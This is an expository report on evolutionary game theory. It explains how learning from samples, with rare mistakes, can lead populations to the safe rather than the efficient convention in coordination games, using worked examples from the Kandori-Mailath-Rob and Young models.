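# How learning from samples can lock a population into an inefficient convention

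## Coordination games, safe and efficient conventions, and learning from samples

In a coordination game, each person does best by matching the others, so more than one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. A pattern is a convention when everyone in a population follows it and expects the others to do so. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, gives other examples: consumers choosing between competing technical standards, workers deciding how much effort to put into a joint task, and drivers settling who gives way at a crossing.

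Driving on the left and driving on the right are about equally good conventions. Often, though, one convention would be better for everybody than another, and the worse one persists because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Whether a population ends up with the worse convention depends partly on how its members learn. People rarely know what everyone else is doing, so they look at a few others, remember a few past encounters, or copy someone who seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour by simple rules like these. Since 1993, its practitioners have disagreed about which conventions such learning leads to.

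### A game with a better and a safer choice

Two people meet, and each chooses A or B without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives what a player earns.

| Player's own choice | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

We will call this the running game. If the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play it, and a share p of them plays A, then an A player earns 8p on average and a B player earns 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p. A is therefore the better reply only when 8p > 6 − 2p, or p > 0.6, even though everyone earns 8 if all play A and only 6 if all play B.

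At exactly 60%, both actions give a payoff of 4.8, which is less than either convention gives. A population split between the two conventions does badly, which is partly why it is hard to move from one to the other.

Economists call games like this stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but need everyone's help to catch a stag. In Mailath's version, the players are workers whose output depends on whoever works least, and effort lowers a worker's payoff. High effort yields 5 if the others also work hard and 0 if they do not, while low effort yields 3 whatever the others do. These numbers differ from those of the running game, but the threshold is the same. With one co-worker, high effort is better only if the other works hard with probability above 60%.

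### Equilibrium, efficiency and safety

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both conventions of the running game qualify. In an all-A population, a player who switches alone to B drops from 8 to 4, and in an all-B population, a player who switches alone to A drops from 6 to 0. The 60–40 mixture is also an equilibrium, but it is fragile because a few more players of either choice make that choice the better reply for everybody.

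Knowing that people will reach an equilibrium therefore does not tell an observer which one. (As Mailath points out, economists often use "coordination failure" for a population that has coordinated on the worse equilibrium. The phrase wrongly suggests that people have failed to match.) Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) presents two standards for comparing the equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives everyone the highest payoff. In the running game, this is all-A, the efficient convention. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action a player would prefer if the opponent were equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, A earns 4 on average and B earns 5, so all-B is the safe convention.

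The same comparison works for any game with two actions. Write a for the payoff when both play A, b for playing A against B, c for playing B against A, and d for both playing B. It is a coordination game if a > c and d > b. A is then the better reply when

$$p > \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

A player who alone switches to B in an all-A population loses a − c, and a player who alone switches to A in an all-B population loses d − b. B is safe when d − b exceeds a − c, because the threshold is then above one half. In the running game, d − b is 6 and a − c is 4, so the threshold is 6/10.

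Efficiency depends on how a compares with d, but that comparison is not in the formula. Suppose everyone who meets an A player receives a bonus of 10, whatever they chose. All-A now pays 18 and all-B pays 6. But a − c is still 4 and d − b is still 6, so the threshold above which A is the better reply is still 60%. A player who works out best replies has no more reason than before to try A, although the efficient convention now pays three times as much as the other. Raising only the payoff to matching on A would lower the threshold. Without the bonus, A would be both efficient and safe if a were more than 10.

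An action with the better worst case is called maximin, which is different from being "safe" in this sense. In the running game, B is both safe and maximin. B guarantees at least 4, while A guarantees nothing. If a rose to 12, B would still be maximin, but A would be the better choice against an evenly split opponent.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced a finer measure for a different problem, how players choose when they lack common knowledge of the game. In the form used in research on learning, an action is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of the population plays it. The condition is stricter when p is lower. In the running game, B is p-dominant for every p above 0.4, and A for every p above 0.6. Safe means ½-dominant, so B is safe and A is not. But B is not ⅓-dominant, because A is the better reply when a third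 of the population plays B and two thirds play A.

### Where the question came from

The philosopher David Lewis wrote a book about conventions in 1969. According to *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018), Lewis argued that conventions might arise among people who follow simple, adaptive rules when they face a coordination problem. Nobody needs to design the convention or agree to it.

Game theorists of the time mostly asked instead what fully rational players would do. In their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten held that where one equilibrium is better for every player, the players "should not have any trouble coordinating their expectations" on it. By that principle, all-A is the obvious outcome of the running game. Harsanyi and Selten also introduced risk dominance, which selects all-B.

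Two people who can talk before playing the running game should manage to reach A. Mailath reports Robert Aumann's objection that a promise to work hard is worthless if a player who shirks still gains when the others work hard, because that player will make the promise whatever they intend. The objection doesn't apply to the running game, because someone who means to play B would rather meet a B player (6) than an A player (4), and so has no motive to talk the other into A. But in a large population of strangers, most people never speak before they meet, and for such populations Mailath considers learning the most defensible account of how an equilibrium comes about.

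The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973 that a pattern of behaviour is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers who act differently does worse than the incumbents. Both conventions in the running game meet this condition. For example, if 5% of an all-B population starts to play A, the newcomers earn 0.4 on average and the incumbents 5.9. The test therefore doesn't favour either convention, and it covers only one disturbance at a time.

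Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected to the second of these limits. Small random shocks hit real populations continually, and by chance they can accumulate to have an effect that no single shock could. Foster and Young defined stability for a system under such shocks and showed that it differs both from evolutionary stability and from the ordinary notion of a state that attracts nearby states. Three years later Michihiro Kandori, Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, applied the idea to people who learn and occasionally make mistakes.

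### Four ways to learn

The simplest assumption is that a player learns the exact share of the population playing each action and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given those shares. If 55% of the population plays A, everyone who reconsiders under this rule picks B.

Such exact knowledge is hard to get. In *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium* (Sandholm 2000), a player instead uses action sampling, observing k others drawn at random and playing a best reply as though they were the whole population. The sample size affects the choice. A player who sees one person at A and one at B chooses B, since half is less than the 60% needed for A, while a player who sees two of three people at A chooses A. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players also reply to incomplete information, but about others' past actions.

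Both rules presuppose that people know the payoffs. Payoff sampling does not: a player tries each action k times and adopts the one that gave the highest total payoff. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) traces the approach to Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Rajiv Sethi in 2000. With a single trial of each action in the running game, A returns 8 or 0 and B returns 4 or 6, so the player adopts A exactly when the trial of A met another A player. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) treats action sampling as more plausible when people know the game but not how others are playing it, and payoff sampling as more plausible when they do not know the payoffs or never learn what others did. The names vary in the literature. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics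 and deterministic equilibrium selection*, use "action sampling" for Sethi's rule, which this report calls payoff sampling.

Imitation is the least demanding way to learn. A player switches to an action because people seen using it earned more, and so, in Mailath's account, needs to know what succeeded but not why. The choice of action depends on whom the player copies. In an evenly split population, a player who copies the group with the higher average payoff chooses B, which earns 5 on average against 4 for A. A player who copies the highest earners chooses A, because A players who met each other earned 8.

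Real people seem to mix these rules. Newton cites experiments that found traces of both best reply and imitation in the same behaviour. All the rules are short-sighted, in that nobody following them plays A at a loss today in the hope of drawing others to A tomorrow. A population that did so would be much harder to lock into an inefficient convention.

### Three meanings of "locked in"

Writers on this subject say that a population is stuck, trapped or locked in, and they do not always mean the same thing.

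One meaning of lock-in is that learning alone cannot move a population out of a convention. A state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. All-B is absorbing under each of the four rules. A player who samples actions sees only B, one who tries both actions gets 0 from A and 6 from B, and an imitator has no A player to copy. All-A is absorbing for the same reasons, so this kind of lock-in applies to the good convention as much as the bad one. The two conventions differ in their basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each. When players reply to the whole population, every start below 60% A ends at all-B and every start above it ends at all-A. Action sampling removes this sharp boundary because, as Sandholm notes, chance in the samples can lead a mixed population to either convention from any start.

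Once people occasionally make mistakes, no convention is absorbing, and the population eventually leaves any state it is in. Sandholm's survey calls a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In many models, the population then spends nearly all of its time in a single convention, wherever it began. Saying that learning locks people into an inefficient convention may mean only that they spend most of their time there in the long run, even though they repeatedly leave and return.

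The remaining meaning concerns waiting time, the expected number of periods before a population leaves one convention for another. In some models it grows exponentially with the size of the population. Oyama and colleagues conclude that when the population is large and mistakes are rare, the convention it reaches first will probably last a very long time, whether or not it is stochastically stable. In the running game, a model may predict that the population spends almost none of its time at all-A in the long run, and also that a population starting there will stay for longer than anyone could watch. A long-run result and the fact that a convention has lasted a century are therefore not evidence for or against each other until someone has worked out the waiting time.

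### Three rival answers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, together with Young, are the main source of the view that learning favours the safe convention. In the running game, B becomes the better reply once a little over 40% of an all-A population play B by mistake, while returning from B to A takes mistakes by more than 60%. If mistakes are rare and equally likely in every state, the population therefore plays mostly B in the long run. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a handbook chapter by Wallace and Young (2015), states the general result that small persistent shocks select the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. Both Sandholm and Oyama et al. reach a related conclusion with small samples and no mistakes, provided the safe action is p-dominant for a low enough p.

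Other theorists disagree and think that the efficient convention has the advantage once people imitate, move about or act together. In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo argued that when a few A players happen to meet one another, they earn more than anyone else, and others copy them. Free movement can have a similar effect, since A players who gather in one place earn 8 each, which gives B players elsewhere a reason to join them. In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015), groups may switch together when every member gains. If an all-B population switches together, each player's payoff rises from 6 to 8. The model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium in two-action coordination games, even where Young's model selects the risk-dominant one.

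Others doubt that either tendency is general. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if the probability of a mistake may depend on the current state of the population, a suitable choice of those probabilities can make any strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who switches alone does worse) the long-run outcome. Mailath, whose result with Kandori and Rob was among those affected, accepted the theorem but observed that the safe convention is again the long-run outcome if mistakes depend only on the difference in payoffs. That reply also requires an assumption about how people regard risk. According to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), in games with the structure of the running game, the stochastically stable convention switches between the payoff-dominant one and the maximin one, here all-B, at a single cut-off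 in the learners' attitude to risk. Glenn Ellison and other economists who stress the problem of waiting times argue that history matters too, because a large population that needs an astronomical number of periods to change its convention will, for practical purposes, have the one it started near.

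## Best replies with rare mistakes in the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model

The best-known argument that the long run favours the safe convention comes from a model without sampling, in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). In each period, N players meet at random to play a game with two actions. Some of them reconsider their choice and play a best reply to the exact number of people using each action. Every player then independently switches by mistake with a small probability ε.

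Mistakes can move the population from one convention to another only if the population is finite. Among infinitely many players, mistakes would average out to the same small share in every period, and an all-B population would never stray far from B. Among ten players, seven may make mistakes in the same period. This is very unlikely in any one period, but it will happen if the game goes on long enough.

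### Inertia, myopia and mutation

One of the model's three hypotheses about people is inertia, which means that not everyone reacts at once to what others are doing. Kandori, Mailath and Rob reason that people observe others imperfectly, may only roughly understand how their payoffs depend on their choices, and may find it costly to change. In the model, though, imperfect observation only slows people down, and a player who does react responds to the true number of people playing each strategy.

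Myopia means that players who react choose the best reply to the current population, ignoring how it may change. Inertia helps to justify this, because if only a few people change at a time, an action that works today will probably work tomorrow. Myopia can also be read as imitation, where people calculate nothing and copy whichever action is doing better. The model covers both readings because it assumes only that the action with the higher average payoff gains users. It also allows anything from one player to the whole population to move in a period, but myopia is harder to justify when many move at once, because the current population is then a poorer guide to the next period's.

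Mutation means that people occasionally choose an action without regard to its payoff. They may be experimenting, or a newcomer who knows nothing about the game may replace a departing player and choose at random. Under the second interpretation, mistakes continue even as the incumbents gain experience, because new people keep arriving.

### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduce the argument with a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two kinds of computer. When two students with the same kind meet, they can exchange software or work together on a paper. Each gains 2 from the meeting if both use the better computer and 1 if both use the worse one. Students with different computers gain nothing from meeting.

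Without mistakes, the number of students who start with each computer determines which one everyone ends up using. Suppose four of the ten students start with the better computer, and that meeting a fellow user is worth 2 to them and 1 to the others. Each of the four finds three fellow users among the other nine students and earns 6/9 on average, while each of the other six finds five and earns 5/9, so the better computer spreads to everyone. If only three students start with it, they earn 4/9 each while the others earn 6/9, so it disappears.

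Now suppose that students occasionally move out and newcomers bring their own computers. Four newcomers with the better computer are enough to tip a dormitory where everyone has the worse one, but it takes seven newcomers with the worse computer to tip a dormitory where everyone has the better one. The probabilities of these events are of the order of ε⁴ and ε⁷, respectively. When ε is one in a hundred, a dormitory with the worse computer is about 1.7 million times as likely to tip in a given period as one with the better computer. Over a very long time, the students will therefore nearly always have the better computer, whichever they started with.

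So rare mistakes do not inherently favour inefficiency. The better computer wins because a mismatch gives a student the same payoff whichever machine the student has. B is safe when d − b exceeds a − c, where a and d are the payoffs to matching on A and on B, and b and c are what the A player and the B player get from a mismatch. If b equals c, this condition reduces to d > a, so the efficient action is also the safe one.

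### The critical number

The boundary between the two basins of attraction has a formula. Let z be the number of A players. Nobody meets themselves, so an A player has z − 1 other A players to meet among N − 1 people, while a B player has z. Their average payoffs are

$$\pi_A(z)=\frac{(z-1)a+(N-z)b}{N-1},\qquad \pi_B(z)=\frac{zc+(N-z-1)d}{N-1}.$$

Setting the two equal and solving for z gives the critical number,

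$$z^*=\frac{N(d-b)+a-d}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

A does better and spreads when it has more than z\* users, and B does when A has fewer. In the dormitory example, where A is the better computer, z\* is 11/3, so A needs at least four users to spread. As N grows, z\*/N approaches the threshold from the previous section.

The running game has a = 8, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 6. With ten players,

$$z^*=\frac{10\times 6+2}{4+6}=6.2.$$

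An all-B population needs seven mistakes to reach the basin of all-A. An all-A population needs only four to reach the basin of all-B, because the six remaining A players are too few to keep A the best reply. The efficient convention, all-A, is now easier to leave, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time at all-B, where everyone earns 6 instead of 8.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob prove the general result for symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria. As mistakes become vanishingly rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention with the larger basin of attraction, which in large populations is the safe convention. They call the states that survive in this limit long-run equilibria, but later papers mostly call them stochastically stable, a term from Foster and Young. The starting point does not affect the result because they take time to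 infinity before taking the probability of a mistake to zero.

Suppose mistakes are rare, but not vanishingly so, and all ten players revise in every period. Each revision then takes the population to either all-A or all-B. The population leaves all-A whenever at least four players make mistakes, and all-B whenever at least seven do.

| Chance that a player errs | Chance of leaving all-A in a period | Chance of leaving all-B in a period | Periods at all-B for each period at all-A |
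|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1% | 0.086% | 140 |
| 10% | 1.28% | 0.00091% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 0.103% | 0.0000082% | 12,500 |

Even when people err one time in five, the population spends more than 99% of its time at the worse convention. Halving the chance of an error multiplies the ratio of time at the worse convention to time at the better one by roughly nine or ten. This factor approaches eight as errors become very rare, because reaching the better convention takes three more mistakes than reaching the worse one. The table shows shares of time, calculated on the assumption that a mistake is equally likely in both conventions. Kandori, Mailath and Rob give separate figures for how long stays last.

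The inefficiency in the running game arises because a B player earns 4 even when meeting an A player. If that payoff were 0, the payoffs within each convention would be unchanged, but the critical number would fall to 62/14, or about 4.4. Five mistakes would then be enough to leave all-B and six would be needed to leave all-A, so the efficient convention, all-A, would be the long-run outcome.

In the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model, a population can get stuck in an inefficient convention even though everyone who revises knows the whole current state of the population and replies to it correctly. If all ten players in a population play B, learning for certain that the other nine play B only gives each player more reason to stay with B. Small samples may make the problem better or worse.

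### Why the jump has to be large

With two conventions, it seems natural to compare how many mistakes it takes to leave each one. The proof has to cover every state, including the mixed ones, so it uses a method from the mathematics of randomly disturbed systems that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed.

A tree has one state as its root and one arrow leaving every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. Each arrow's cost is the number of mistakes the move requires, so moves that learning makes by itself have a cost of zero. Newton defines cost more generally, as the rate at which a move's probability vanishes as mistakes become rare; a probability that shrinks like ε⁴ has a cost of 4. The stochastically stable states are the roots of the trees with the lowest total cost.

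In the running game, most arrows require no mistakes, because learning leads from any state with one to six A players to all-B, and from any state with seven to nine to all-A. A tree rooted at all-B therefore needs only four mistakes, all on the arrow out of all-A. A tree rooted at all-A needs seven to leave all-B. A tree rooted at any mixed state also needs more than four. For example, a tree rooted at the state with three A players needs four mistakes to leave all-A and three more to get from all-B to that state. Each state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over the trees rooted at it, and as ε shrinks, only the trees with the fewest mistakes matter. All-A therefore gets a share of order ε³ relative to all-B.

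The tree method also shows why the escape is sudden. Suppose that learning converts one player per period back to B. With one mistake per period, learning undoes each mistake before the next arrives. With two mistakes per period, the number of A players grows by one per period after the first, so reaching seven A players takes six periods and twelve mistakes. Seven mistakes in a single period have the same effect, and since ε⁷ is vastly larger than ε¹², any escape will almost always happen this way. If by chance nobody revises for a while, the mistakes can arrive over several periods, but seven are still needed.

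This depends on there being no intermediate steady states along the way. Ellison (2000) showed that evolution is faster when a population can move between such states in small steps, because learning does not undo its progress while it waits at one for the next few mistakes. The running game has none under random matching, but it may have many when people interact mainly with their neighbours.

The same calculation may explain why large teams have more trouble reaching the efficient convention than pairs do. Suppose high effort earns a worker 8 if everyone in the team works hard and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 3. In teams of two, high effort is the better reply once more than 37.5% of the workforce works hard, so it has the larger basin of attraction. In teams of three, both of a worker's colleagues have to work hard, so the threshold rises to about 61%, and in teams of ten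 it is about 90%. The efficient convention still earns each worker 8, but in larger teams fewer mistakes are enough to upset it.

### Small populations

Sandholm (1998), in *Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution*, pointed out that players in the 1993 model compare their own payoff with that of people using the other action. But a B player who switches to A changes the population, so they will not earn exactly what A players earn now. The difference can be important in a small population, which is why the theorem is stated for large ones.

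Suppose that matching on A pays 12 instead of 8, which makes A safe as well as efficient, and that everyone who meets an A player also receives a bonus of 20, whatever they chose. The bonus should have no effect on anyone's decision. But with ten players, each B player can meet one more A player than each A player can, so B players collect the bonus more often and B looks better than it is. The critical number rises to about 6.1, so it takes seven mistakes to leave all-B and only four to leave all-A. All-B is therefore favoured in the long run, although it is neither efficient nor safe. Paul Rhode and Mark Stegeman showed in 1996 that, even without mistakes, comparing payoffs in this way can lead players to an action that is inferior whatever the others do.

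Sandholm replaced the comparison with a rule he called clever, in which players work out what they would earn if they alone switched. With that rule, the safe convention is a long-run equilibrium in a population of any size. The other convention may be one too if the population is even-numbered and the threshold is very close to one half. In the example with the bonus, leaving all-B now takes four mistakes and leaving all-A takes six, so the safe convention, A, is the long-run equilibrium. Players need more information to use the clever rule, because they must know the payoffs, the size of the population and its current state.

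With the repair, six mistakes are now enough to leave all-B in the original running game, because a B player who sees six A players among nine others does better by switching to A. Leaving all-A takes only four, so the efficient convention is still not selected. The criticism corrects the theorem for small groups but does not change the result in this game.

### Networks and deeper reasoning

Most people deal with some members of a population far more than with others, and it was not obvious that the result would still hold in that case. As Newton recounts, the 1993 proofs covered populations in which everyone interacts equally with everyone else. In the same year, Lawrence Blume proved a similar result for any network, but with mistakes that become less likely the more payoff they lose. For equally likely mistakes, the general question stayed open until Peski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance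 and asymmetric dynamics*, gave a condition that implies the safe convention is stochastically stable on every network.

Peski's condition compares a neighbourhood with its mirror image, in which every neighbour plays the other action, and requires B's lead in the mirror image to be larger than A's lead in the original. For example, if a player of the running game has four neighbours and three of them play A, then A earns 24 in total and B earns 18, so A leads by 6. In the mirror image, three neighbours play B and one plays A, so B earns 22 and A earns 8, and B leads by 14. The same comparison favours B in every other neighbourhood. When the condition holds for every player, all-B keeps a positive share of the time in the long run, and showing this doesn't require counting the mistakes along each possible route. On some networks other states may keep a share too.

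Players might also get stuck because they are short-sighted. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2022) test this on what they describe as "the best known result in this literature". In their model, a player at level 1 expects everyone else to carry on as before, a player at level 2 expects the others to reply to current behaviour, and so on up to players who reason their way to an equilibrium every period. Deeper reasoning can make outcomes worse in the short run. If Alice plays A and Bob plays B, and both are at level 2, each expects the other to switch and so stays put, and they can fail to coordinate indefinitely.

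In the long run, however, the safe convention prevails at every level, even when levels differ between players or change at random. In the running game, a player who expects B loses 6 by playing A, and a player who expects A loses 4 by playing B. Nax and Newton assume that mistakes that lose more are rarer, so mistakes towards B are more common than mistakes towards A. With logit choice and the noise set to 1, the probabilities are about 1.8% for a mistake towards B and 0.25% for a mistake towards A. This holds whether or not the player's expectation is correct.

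This supports the safe convention more strongly than the 1993 theorem does alone, although the players still only try to predict what others will do and never try to influence it.

### Two populations that adjust at different speeds

In a single population, how fast people adjust has no effect on which convention has the larger basin, because everyone responds to the same number, which is either above or below z\*. Kandori, Mailath and Rob noticed that this no longer holds when the players come from two separate populations, and gave an example in which the relative speeds of adjustment change the long-run outcome.

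In a variant of the running game, ten buyers and ten sellers trade in random pairs and must match on A or B. Buyers have the payoffs of the running game, so they prefer A only if more than 60% of sellers use it. Sellers also earn 8 from matching on A and 6 from matching on B, but get nothing from a mismatch, so they prefer A if more than about 43% of buyers use it. Both buyers and sellers earn more when everyone uses A than when everyone uses B.

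Suppose first that all the buyers adjust before any seller does. Only the sellers' mistakes then have a lasting effect, because the buyers correct their own before the sellers respond. Starting from all-B, seven sellers must err before the buyers switch to A, and the remaining sellers then follow. Starting from all-A, five mistakes by sellers are enough to make the buyers switch to B (after four, the buyers are indifferent, and we assume that they stay with A). The long run therefore favours B, the inefficient convention.

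If the sellers adjust faster, only the buyers' mistakes matter. Five mistakes are enough to move the sellers from B to A, and six are needed to move them back. The long run now favours the efficient convention, although the payoffs and the probability of a mistake are unchanged. The faster group decides the outcome because its members respond to the other group's mistakes before those mistakes disappear, so the long run favours the action that is safer for the faster group.

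## Sampling from memory in Young's model

People in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model know exactly what everyone else is doing, but in the model Young published the same year, they know only how a few recent encounters went. Young called the process adaptive play. It suits dealings that each person has only rarely. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, give the example of house buyers, who may never have bid for a house before but know something about earlier sales.

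Suppose that landlords and tenants play the running game, with A and B as two kinds of contract. Both sides have the payoffs of the running game. One deal takes place in each period, as follows:

1. Chance picks one landlord and one tenant from two large groups.
2. Each of them hears about k deals, picked at random from the last m. They hear about separate samples, and no deal appears twice in the same sample.
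3. The landlord looks at how many tenants in the sample chose A, expects this tenant to choose A with the same frequency, and gives a best reply. The tenant does the same with the landlords in the other sample.
4. Now and then, with a small probability ε, a player ignores the sample and chooses at random.
5. The new deal enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

Only the record of the last m deals carries over from one period to the next. If both sides chose A in all of them, every sample contains only A, and both sides will choose A again unless one makes a mistake. In this model, a convention is a record in which every deal is the same in this way.

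### Full information can prevent agreement

Suppose for now that players make no mistakes, the record holds three deals, and everyone hears about all three, so k = m = 3. A player chooses A after seeing that the other side chose it at least twice, because two thirds is more than the 60% that A needs. In the last three deals, the landlords chose A, A, B and the tenants chose B, B, A. The next landlord sees one A and chooses B, while the next tenant sees two and chooses A, which is another mismatch. The mismatches continue because after any three in a row, one side has chosen A at least twice and the other at most once, so exactly one of the next two players chooses A.

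The two sides therefore never agree. Each plays A half the time, earning 0, and B the other half, earning 4. Each side averages 2, less than the 6 that everyone would earn at the worse convention.

Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, describes the same failure in a game where one player must yield and the other must not. If the two players have always made the same choice as each other, they see the same record, give the same reply and fail again, however long the record is. Remembering everything does not help either. In fictitious play, an older model, players reply to the other side's entire past. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) recounts an example of Young's in which such players miscoordinate in every later round, even though the overall frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium.

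### How chance produces a convention

Now suppose the record is the same but each player hears about only one of the three deals. Someone who hears of an A expects A and chooses it, and someone who hears of a B chooses B. The table shows the case in which every player happens to hear of a B.

| | Landlords' last three choices | Tenants' last three choices | Chance that both choose B next |
|---|---|---|---|
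| At the start | A, A, B | B, B, A | 2/9 |
| One deal later | A, B, B | B, A, B | 4/9 |
| Two deals later | B, B, B | A, B, B | 2/3 |
| Three deals later | B, B, B | B, B, B | 1 |

After three deals, no A is left on the record, so all-B lasts forever. The probability of this run is 16/243, or about 6.6%. A run in which every player hears of an A is equally likely from the same start, and it would have made all-A permanent. Every player replied correctly to what they had heard, but whether later generations would earn 6 or 8 depended on chance.

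With samples of one, the payoffs don't affect the outcome, because players repeat what they heard. The payoffs do matter if players hear about two of the three deals. A player who hears of one A and one B now chooses B, and only one who hears of two As chooses A. From the same start, the next landlord will hear of at least one B and so choose B. The next tenant also chooses B with probability 2/3, which makes all-B certain. If the tenant chooses A instead, the mismatches may continue a little longer, but they can only end at all-B.

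### How much players have to miss

Young's convergence theorem covers a broad class of games, called weakly acyclic. In these games, players can get from any combination of choices to a strict equilibrium by switching one at a time to best replies. Let L be the number of switches needed from the worst starting point. Adaptive play without mistakes is then certain to reach a convention if

$$k \le \frac{m}{L+2}.$$

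In the running game, any mismatch becomes a match if one player switches, so L is 1 and players may sample up to a third of the record.

The proof shows that a lucky run of samples can always settle the population on a convention. For k periods, all the landlords and tenants might hear about the same k old deals, so all the landlords make one choice and all the tenants make one choice. If the two choices differ, the next k landlords might hear only about the recent deals and switch to match the tenants, while the tenants keep hearing about the old ones. The players after them might hear only about matching deals. The record has to be several times as long as the sample so that the old deals stay on it throughout. Such a run may be very unlikely, but as Bokrantz explains, its probability within some fixed number of periods is at least a positive number p, whatever the record. The chance that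 the population is still unsettled after r attempts is therefore at most (1 − p)^r, which shrinks to zero as r grows.

For games with two actions, later writers have mostly used the looser bound k ≤ m/2, but even this is stricter than necessary. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*, calculated the exact long-run behaviour of adaptive play for records and samples of up to four, and suspected from the results that the bound could be dropped. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that in coordination games with two actions, any incomplete sampling is enough for players to settle on a convention, even if they sample 99 of the last 100 deals. The old bound excluded that case and the example with two deals out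 of three.

Holdahl and van den Nouweland also proved that the degree of sampling does not affect which conventions are most likely in the long run. Incomplete information is needed for the two sides to agree, but making it more incomplete does not shift the outcome towards the safe convention. The payoffs cause that shift once people make mistakes.

### Four mistakes against five

Suppose the record holds 16 deals and each player samples eight of them. A player needs at least five As in the sample to choose A, because four is only 50%.

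Suppose everyone is choosing A, and then four tenants choose B by mistake. If the next landlord hears about all four, together with four As, the landlord will choose B. The chance of hearing about all four is about 3.8%, no matter how rare mistakes are. While the four mistakes remain on the record, later landlords may hear about them too. Once four landlords have chosen B, a tenant may hear about those four and also choose B, as a best reply rather than by mistake. From then on, the population can reach all-B without any further mistakes. To leave all-B, five players on the same side must choose A by mistake.

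Young calls the number of mistakes a move requires its resistance, which is the same as its cost in the trees of the previous section. Here the resistance is 4 from all-A to all-B and 5 in the other direction. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the ratio of time spent at all-A to time spent at all-B also falls by a factor of about ten. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time at all-B, the safe convention, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

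In adaptive play, a mistake stays on the record for m periods, so the mistakes needed to leave a convention can accumulate over time, whereas in the model without sampling they must happen all at once. The number needed depends on how many deals people hear about, not on the size of the population. With samples of 16, it takes seven mistakes to leave all-A and ten to leave all-B, so both conventions last longer and the advantage of the safe one grows. With samples of three, two mistakes are enough to leave either convention, and both are stochastically stable. Young's result that only the safe convention is stochastically stable therefore requires samples that are not too small.

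Rare mistakes cannot replace incomplete sampling. Wicks and Greenwald considered a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers the ballet and the other football. When each remembers the other's last two choices and uses both, the couple spend a third of their time in the long run at each convention and the remaining third in a cycle in which they always go to different events. Mistakes sometimes end the cycle, but they restart it just as easily.

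### How the sample is drawn

Young assumed that a player cannot hear about the same deal twice. Sjaak Hurkens's 1995 variant allows this by having players sample with replacement. Bokrantz points out that one mistake may then be enough to upset either convention, because a player can hear about it several times and mistake the reports for separate deals. In the long run, the population follows each convention for a positive share of the time, and the theorem linking stochastic stability to the safe convention no longer holds.

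The safe convention, B, keeps a limited advantage in the running game when players sample with replacement. Suppose a player samples eight times from a record of 16 deals. If the record contains a single B, the player has about a 0.09% chance of drawing it at least four times, which is enough to choose B. If the record contains a single A, the player has about a 0.005% chance of drawing it at least five times, which is enough to choose A. The first error is therefore about 19 times as likely as the second. This ratio stays the same however rare mistakes become, whereas in Young's version the advantage grows without limit. Hurkens's version, which uses sampling with replacement, may be closer than Young's to the situation of people who hear the same story from several friends.

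Aurell and Karreskog object to the fixed length of the record. In Young's model, each deal counts equally for m periods and then disappears. When players have no stable pair of actions to settle on, the resulting cycles may reflect this assumption more than how people behave. In Aurell and Karreskog's model, deals stay in the record forever but are less likely to be sampled as they age. If each deal is 90% as likely to be sampled as the one after it, the latest accounts for 10% of what people hear and the tenth most recent for about 4%. When mistakes are rare, behaviour in the long run still concentrates on sets of actions that nobody has a reason to leave. In a coordination game, the smallest such sets are the conventions.

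People may also have samples of different sizes. In Young's bargaining model, which builds on adaptive play, two groups make demands on a fixed sum and get nothing if the demands together exceed it. Someone who has heard about only a few encounters will lower their demand after a few high demands from the other side, so a group does worse if some of its members have very small samples.

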